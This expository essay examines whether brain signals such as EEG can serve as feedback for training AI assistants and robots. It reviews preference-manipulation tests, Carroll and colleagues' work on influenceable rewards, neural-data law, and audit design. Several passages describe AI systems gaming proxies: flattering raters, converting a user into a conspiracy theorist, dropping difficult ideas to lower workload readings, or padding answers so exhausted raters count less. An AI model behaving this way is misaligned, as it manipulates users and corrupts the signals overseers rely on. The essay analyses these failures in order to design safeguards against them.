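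An assistant could score its actions by the preferences a person held before it influenced her. *Compass (2026)* describes a video feed built on this idea. People write down what they want from the feed on reflection, and the system steers recommendations back toward those preferences when their viewing habits conflict with them. This test would catch an assistant that slowly turned someone who wanted to sleep early into a night owl. It might miss the false wine label, which gave the drinker what she asked for if she had said only that she wanted wine she would enjoy. The test also favors a person's original preferences even when they are harmful. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot. A chatbot that served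 his original preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Another test is to tell people exactly what the assistant did and ask whether they approve. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster (2026)* presents an interface that shows users a language model's manipulative tactics, which would make this test easier to run. The test fits the definition of rational persuasion in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)*, which includes the idea that honest persuasion survives scrutiny. Most wine buyers would object if they learned that their $45 bottle was worth $5. But disclosure comes too late if the influence has already changed the person's judgment. A person may be grateful to an assistant that turned them into a conspiracy theorist. The woman with the abusive partner may also thank her friend for the guilt trip, but her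 approval doesn't show that her friend didn't manipulate her.

How long an effect lasts is not a reliable sign of whether it is a real benefit. A developer could ask people again after two weeks, when the excitement has worn off, but a good joke is worth hearing even if nobody remembers it, and habits and addictions can last for years. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks (2026)* points out that people who keep choosing the same thing may be showing a stable preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both.

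Preferences also change without any manipulation. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the cases were repeated over three to five sessions within about two weeks. People changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time, most often when the case was difficult. Some participants seemed to have simplified how they decided, and others were inconsistent in no particular direction.

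A persistence test would have to detect an assistant's effect on top of these ordinary changes. Suppose 15 percent of people change their minds without an assistant and 17 percent do with one. With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so a company could miss the two-point effect, even though it would mean that 20,000 more people in every million changed their minds.

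The obvious test for the wine is to remove the cue, by pouring the same wine without a label and seeing whether people still prefer it. This is probably the most useful of the five tests when an influence depends on one removable feature. But some cues are part of what people value. A child's drawing is worth more to her father than an identical drawing by a stranger, and removing her name from it would destroy a real benefit. Other cues have no neutral version. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if their surgeon says that 90 percent survive than if he says that 10 percent die, and he has to put it one way or the other. Removing a cue also fails when the cue has already changed the person. The viewer would still have her habit of watching whenever she is bored, even if whatever created it were removed.

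Finally, developers could track users' sleep, debts, health and friendships. An assistant that raised the value signal while its users slept less and borrowed more would look suspicious. These outcomes are better evidence about benefit than about manipulation, though. An assistant could manipulate someone into a healthier diet by frightening her with invented statistics, and her blood pressure would still improve. A poor outcome doesn't prove manipulation either, since someone may knowingly give up sleep and savings to start a theatre company.

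All five tests need a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention (2026)* explains why this comparison is difficult for AI assistants. An answer can be accurate and balanced and still steer a user toward a purchase several steps later. To prove that it did, someone has to estimate what the user would have done without the suggestion.

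An influence can pass every test and still arguably be manipulation. Suppose a woman who wants a hobby asks an assistant for help finding one, and it steers her toward cycling because the assistant's maker earns a commission on bicycles. Two years later, without any further suggestions, she still loves cycling, is fitter and has new friends. When she learns about the commission, she doesn't mind. Whether the assistant manipulated her depends on the definition, because it hid the reason for its advice but didn't leave her with a false belief about cycling or exploit a weakness.

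### Preferences that an AI system can change

Tests based on a person's preferences are difficult partly because the assistant can change those preferences. Standard reinforcement learning uses a fixed function R to score what happens. To model changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues use R_θ instead, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including her beliefs, emotions and preferences. The assistant's actions can change θ as well as the world, so the same person may score the same event differently at different times.

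In one of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates this and scores it at −100, but seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores more of it at +100. Over three steps, the conspiracy theories earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the values he has at each moment, but −300 by his original values. If showing him nothing scores 0, a system that maximizes his reactions as they happen will convert him.

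An assistant that learned over months from a viewer's live brain readings would have this objective, since each reading reflects the values she has at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, such a system always has an incentive to change someone if it plans far enough ahead and the change allows higher average scores. Shorter planning doesn't solve the problem, because clickbait raises scores immediately and a system needs some foresight to learn that clickbait makes people lose trust.

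They compare eight objectives, and all of them have serious flaws. Six are in the table.

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system makes her easier to please |
| The person at the end | Any change is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| The person at the start | Her original values are locked in |
| The person she would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping her improve on that |
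| The person now, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still works, and the system can't plan |
| Every person she might become, all of whom must find the system at least as good as nothing | Often the only permitted action is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues say current chatbot training is closest to the second and fifth rows. People judge an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

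Freezing someone's original values causes problems beyond Charlie's therapy, even though it looks like the safest choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it will keep him one, and try to draw him back if he begins to have doubts. Retraining the system on his latest values may not help, because by then he may again say that he wants more conspiracy theories.

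Like the assistant that could make someone love running, a system that serves a person's frozen values may still change him, and he may hate the result. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, so the system encourages him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it. The system keeps pushing him because it still scores his life by his old ambition, even though he loses 10 points at every step by his new values.

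Some researchers would regulate changes in people's preferences instead of trying to prevent them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an AI system should improve people's well-being within five limits:

- It should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants and her deeper commitments.
- She should still endorse what happened when she looks back.
- Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would otherwise have gone.
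- Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The limit on false beliefs would rule out the wine label. The limit on speed might rule out Bob's conversion, but it has the same weakness as any test of later approval.

The third limit needs a baseline, a prediction of how the person's preferences would have developed without the system or with a different one. Suppose an assistant moves someone's liking for opera 2 points away from the baseline for 50 weeks. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance at every step, so with weekly steps this change uses 100 points of the allowance, while a one-week craze of the same size uses 2. The limit therefore restricts lasting changes most, including most of what people get from education. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of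 with no intervention. They also admit that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for someone whose existing path involves addiction or violence, because helping that person may require a large change.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics (2026)* puts less weight on whether people get what they seem to want than on whether they have real options, understand the consequences, and can refuse, leave or change their goals. An assistant that made itself painful to give up would fail this test, even if its users were satisfied. The test is a sensible safeguard, and developers can check parts of it without agreeing on whose preferences count. But people who are free to leave can still be misled, as the wine drinkers were.

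Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences are changing without a theory of how to do it. But a friend usually has less to gain from the change and doesn't adjust her behaviour in response to headset readings.

### What the law covers

Most laws on neural data regulate how companies collect and share it, not how they use it to influence people. California added neural data to its list of sensitive personal information in 2024, which gives consumers some power to limit its use. The law covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". It would cover EEG data that an assistant recorded from a viewer, but probably not an encoding model's predictions of how a typical brain would respond to each video, because nobody would have measured the viewer's brain.

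Colorado also passed a law in 2024, and the state requires companies to get consent before processing sensitive data. But the law protects neural data as a kind of biological data, which it defines as data used or intended for identifying people, so a company that used EEG only to estimate how much someone liked a film could argue that the law doesn't apply. Montana and Connecticut passed their own protections in 2025.

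Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator, Guido Girardi. The case concerned how his recordings were stored and used, so the court did not decide how it would treat an assistant that raised a user's value signal with her consent.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and freedom of thought, and for better regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. The assistant with a thousand videos fits that description of a product fairly well. But the recommendation is binding only where governments write it into law.

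The European Union's AI Act comes closest to addressing the problem. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

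The Act's ban on manipulative techniques covers their effects as well as their aims, and according to its introductory text, a company need not have intended the harm. The ban could therefore apply to a system that discovers a trick during training that nobody planned. Under the same text, harm can build up over time, so many nights of lost sleep might count even if one would not.

Still, raising a value signal is not illegal in itself. The false wine label would probably cause too little harm to fall under the ban, although ordinary consumer law forbids lying about prices. The list of protected weaknesses doesn't include loneliness, and a regulator would also have to show that the viewer watching at one in the morning would otherwise have gone to bed. Showing that requires the same comparison that makes the five tests difficult.

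The Act could also affect the training stage. It bans systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety purposes, and its introductory text lists satisfaction as one of these emotions. A company in Europe that put EEG caps on its paid raters to measure their satisfaction with a chatbot's answers might break this rule, even if the chatbot never manipulated anyone.

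## The case for using brain data as evidence and not as a target

Some researchers favour using brain recordings to help people judge what is good for someone, but never as the thing an AI system maximizes. For example, a headset can't distinguish a false wine label from a better wine, but it could help someone decide which wines to taste blind. Zhu would have AI systems optimize an explicit welfare criterion, with neural data as only "one class of inputs and constraints". Bernheim similarly uses dopamine evidence to decide which of the alcoholic's choices to trust.

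### A reading assistant with a headset

Zhu offers regulators and designers a six-step checklist for using brain data. Suppose a company applies the checklist to a reading assistant for university students. A student wears an EEG headset while reading a textbook, and the assistant offers a simpler explanation whenever her mental workload stays high. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (2025) describes a similar AI tutor that combines a language model with continuous EEG tracking of a learner's engagement.

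| Zhu's step | The company's answer | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Define and justify a welfare criterion | She can answer questions about the chapter a week later, without studying longer than she planned | Yes, if she chose this goal |
| Specify a model of how she learns and decides | She learns best when the text is neither too easy nor too hard | Yes |
| Validate the brain measure | Workload decoders have worked on several tasks, including reading | Partly |
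| Consider other models that fit the same data | High workload could mean that she is lost or that she is working something out | Not with EEG alone |
| Find where her choices depart from the criterion | She skips a proof she needs when her workload peaks | Yes, but the criterion makes this a mistake, not the EEG |
| Plan a fair and lawful way to use it | Readings stay on her laptop, and the assistant also works without the headset | Depends on who buys it |

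The evidence for the workload measure is promising but limited. In *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to tell mental subtraction from rest in two men. It was right 68 percent of the time for one and 81 percent for the other. They then applied it to each man during a spelling contest run by an AI voice agent. Decoded workload tended to rise as the words got harder, but the rise was statistically reliable for only one of the men.

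The other man's workload fell in the last rounds, and the researchers think he may have given up. A reading assistant could similarly mistake a student who stops trying on a difficult page for one who finds it easy. Asking the student one question about the page would distinguish the two cases, so the company should use the EEG to decide when to ask.

Who sees the readings also affects whether they are useful. If teachers could see the readings, students would have a reason to skim confusing material, and the assistant would lose the signal it needs.

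An older experiment suggests that this kind of product can work. In *Passive Brain-Computer Interfaces for Enhanced Human-Robot Interaction*, Szafir and Mutlu had a robot tell students a story. When a student's EEG engagement fell below a threshold, the robot spoke louder, made more eye contact or nodded. These students remembered significantly more of the story than students whose robot did the same things at random times. The researchers used the EEG only to time the robot's actions, and judged the result by what the students remembered.

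Zhu's checklist has gaps, though. It sets no minimum accuracy, and it requires a criterion, which is easy to state for an exam but much harder for an assistant that also talks with people about divorce. Zhu asks whether a brain measure remains valid across tasks and people, but not whether it remains valid when a model is optimized against it. The company could validate its decoder on ordinary textbooks and then train the assistant to write text that keeps workload low, and the assistant could do this by leaving out the difficult ideas.

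### Weights, flags, vetoes and audits

Donoso's idea of weighting ratings by the rater's confidence could be extended to mental workload. If a rater's workload suggests that she was lost by the second paragraph, her rating of the whole answer probably deserves less trust. Developers would have to compare each workload reading with the rater's own usual level. Otherwise, if someone works in her second language and her workload is high all day, her ratings would count for less than everyone else's.

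Gherman and Zander (2025), in *Towards neuroadaptive chatbots*, recorded EEG from 13 people as they read statements one word at a time. A decoder distinguished false statements from true ones with 66 percent accuracy, and morally charged words from neutral ones with 78 percent. But it could not distinguish moral agreement with a statement from disagreement. An editor could still use the moral signal to flag passages worth checking, but it would be a bad target for optimization because text that outraged readers would score as well as text that pleased them.

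If a problem is rare, most of a brain decoder's flags for it will be wrong. *Decoding user satisfaction during reading of pre-defined question–answer pairs* (Park, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) reports a decoder that distinguished chatbot answers readers found very satisfying from ones they found very dissatisfying 81 percent of the time. That figure is probably optimistic, because the decoder was trained and tested on the same 30 people and only on the most extreme ratings, about half of the trials. Suppose a distress decoder caught 81 percent of distressing passages and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the others. If 5 percent of passages were distressing, only 18 percent of its flags would be correct. That would be accurate enough to justify asking a reader whether she wants to continue, but not calling her doctor.

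The same decoder would be much more useful for an audit, which checks a system that developers have trained on other feedback. Suppose a new version of the assistant, trained on ratings, raises the share of distressing passages from 5 to 10 percent. The decoder then flags 25 percent of all passages, up from 22 percent. With 5,000 independent readings for each version, this difference is more than three times its standard error, even though most individual flags are wrong. But a new version might also cause more false alarms, perhaps because its sentences are longer, so the auditors should interview some readers.

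The EEG system that Zhang and colleagues built is a veto, because it rejects pictures without changing the image generator. A veto works best on a system that is already good. Suppose it is right 81 percent of the time about both good and bad pictures. GPT-4o's first picture satisfied people 65 percent of the time, so about 89 percent of the pictures that passed the first check would be good. Stable Diffusion XL's first picture satisfied them only 3 percent of the time. If redrawing never improved its pictures, just 13 percent of those that eventually passed would be good, because the veto would have to check so many bad pictures and would pass some by mistake. In the experiment, a language model rewrote the prompts between attempts, and the final figure was 28 percent.

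For most people, a button would work better than an EEG veto. The case for an EEG veto is much stronger for people who may be unable to speak or press a button, such as those with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. Zhang and colleagues designed their system for these users.

### Error signals in robot training

When people notice a mistake, EEG usually shows a characteristic response, called an error-related potential, within half a second. The response is involuntary, so someone watching a robot can give feedback without doing anything. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used it as the reward for a robot learning what people's gestures meant. With seven people and a simulated robot, the decoder for this response averaged 91 percent accuracy across mistakes and correct actions. The researchers then tried the method on a real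 robot.

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 laboratory studies, with average detection accuracies from 54 to 87 percent. In most of them, the researchers made the robot err in 20 to 35 percent of trials. A reliable robot errs far less often, so a larger share of the detected errors would be false alarms.

The study that detected mistakes from EEG with 54 percent accuracy, in only two people, is a good example of using a weak signal as a flag. A robot arm chose targets for drilling. When the EEG suggested a mistake, the system checked the supervisor's muscle activity for a hand gesture and used it to correct the choice. The combined system got 97 percent of the targets right.

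Another study in the review analysed EEG recordings afterwards to test whether the signals could have triggered an emergency stop when a robot crushed or dropped something. Two others found that the error response weakens when people are bored or have a high mental workload. A robot therefore shouldn't treat the absence of an error signal as approval, especially from someone who has been watching it all day.

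Other researchers have added the error signal to a robot's reward, much as Donoso would add B to a chatbot's. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated arm to move an object past obstacles. The reward at each step was

reward = task reward + α(0.5 − p)

where p is the decoder's estimate of the probability that the observer saw a mistake. The weight α made a large difference:

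| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22% | 33% | 30% | 37% | 26% | 14% |
| Average collisions | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

At the highest weight, the arm had the fewest collisions but also failed most often. The researchers think it became too cautious. The formula rewards this caution, because an arm that hovers without alarming anyone (for example, at p = 0.2) earns 0.3α at every step, even if it never finishes the task.

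*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, reports a similar experiment in which the highest weight tried, 0.7, worked best. The best weight therefore differed between the two experiments, and a developer could hardly have guessed it for one from the other. Late in Kim's training runs, robot arms with EEG feedback succeeded 39 percent of the time, compared with zero for arms given only a reward for finishing and a penalty for collisions, and 54 percent for arms with a detailed hand-designed reward.

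Both experiments replayed EEG from 12 people who had watched a different robot, and nobody watched either arm. It is unclear how the recordings were matched to what the arms were doing. The results show how learning responds to feedback of this quality, but not how people would react to these arms.

*An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a brain signal to train a simulated robot. The signal came from recordings of blood oxygen in the brains of 21 people who watched or steered a robot as it moved an object. Adding the signal to the reward helped little or not at all, while using it to choose which past attempts the robot should study again helped modestly. Choosing attempts this way is close to using brain data as a weight, because it changes what the robot learns from without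 changing what counts as success.

The largest improvement came from using the signal to adjust the robot's estimates of each action's reward, which is closer to using it as a target, so these results don't clearly favour the cautious approach. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that their labels came from a near-optimal program and may not match what the participants thought, and that they have not yet compared the method with other kinds of human feedback.

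### Keeping the signal out of training

A brain signal serves as evidence only as long as the AI system gains nothing by changing it. This is hard to arrange when the goal can't be observed directly. For example, a company that wants its assistant to improve a student's long-term understanding has to estimate that understanding. If it scores the assistant by 0.8 × quiz result + 0.2 × EEG reading, the assistant is still rewarded for raising the EEG reading, just with a smaller weight.

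Using the EEG only to decide when to give a quiz is better. But if wrong answers lower the assistant's score, it can still raise its score by keeping her workload reading steady so that she faces fewer quizzes. The company could prevent this by scoring the assistant only on quizzes given at random times.

Weighted ratings have a similar loophole. If ratings from exhausted people count for less, an assistant could gain by making a weak answer long and dense, because reading it would exhaust people and so their harsh ratings would have little effect.

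A veto can influence training even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose the company trains the assistant to increase reading time, and the headset blocks passages that seem to cause distress. A blocked passage gets no reading time, so training will favour passages that aren't blocked, including distressing ones that the decoder misses. To prevent this, the company would have to score blocked passages another way, such as by asking an editor to rate them. Deleting them from the records wouldn't be enough if the company later trained a model to imitate the remaining passages, because they would all have passed the veto.

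Audits are easier to protect because they can take place after training, with different people and a different decoder. But developers can still overfit to an audit by using it to choose which version to release. If they audit 20 equally distressing versions and release the one with the lowest reading, it will look about 1.9 standard errors less distressing than average by luck alone. They should repeat the audit on the chosen version with new readers.

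Developers also have to act on a bad result, or the audit is pointless. If they retrain the system until the reading improves, the audit has become a target. It would be safer to interview readers to find out why they were distressed, fix that problem, and then run a new audit. Even this gradually fits the system to the audit's methods, so the auditors would need to change them from time to time.

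### Ratings and clicks are already targets

Enthusiasts can reply that companies already optimize ratings and clicks, which have similar flaws, so it seems arbitrary to forbid them from optimizing a brain signal. Zhu warns that algorithms that maximize clicks may lead people to consume too much harmful content, narrow their preferences and weaken their self-control. Park and colleagues point out that people with very good or very bad experiences are the most likely to leave a rating. Gherman and Zander add that developers choose and train raters to agree with each other.

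This is a fair challenge to anyone who regards ratings as safe, but a second flawed measure helps only if it fails in different cases. Suppose ratings and a brain signal each wrongly approve 10 percent of bad answers. If their errors are independent, both approve only 1 percent of bad answers. If both approve the same flattering answers, the figure stays at 10 percent, and training an AI system to satisfy both will push it toward those answers.

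A person's brain data and ratings can also conflict. Suppose a student is annoyed when an assistant corrects her essay, and her EEG shows it, but she still gives the correction the highest rating. A developer who treats the EEG as evidence can ask her about the annoyance and keep her rating. Adding the EEG to the reward would instead penalize the assistant for a correction she was glad to get.

The flaws in ratings and clicks are also a reason to use them as evidence rather than as targets where a better target is available. For a textbook chapter, a quiz a week later is a better target than ratings, clicks or EEG. A conversation about a divorce has no comparable test, so developers would probably still train on ratings and could use brain data only to find some of the ratings they should doubt.
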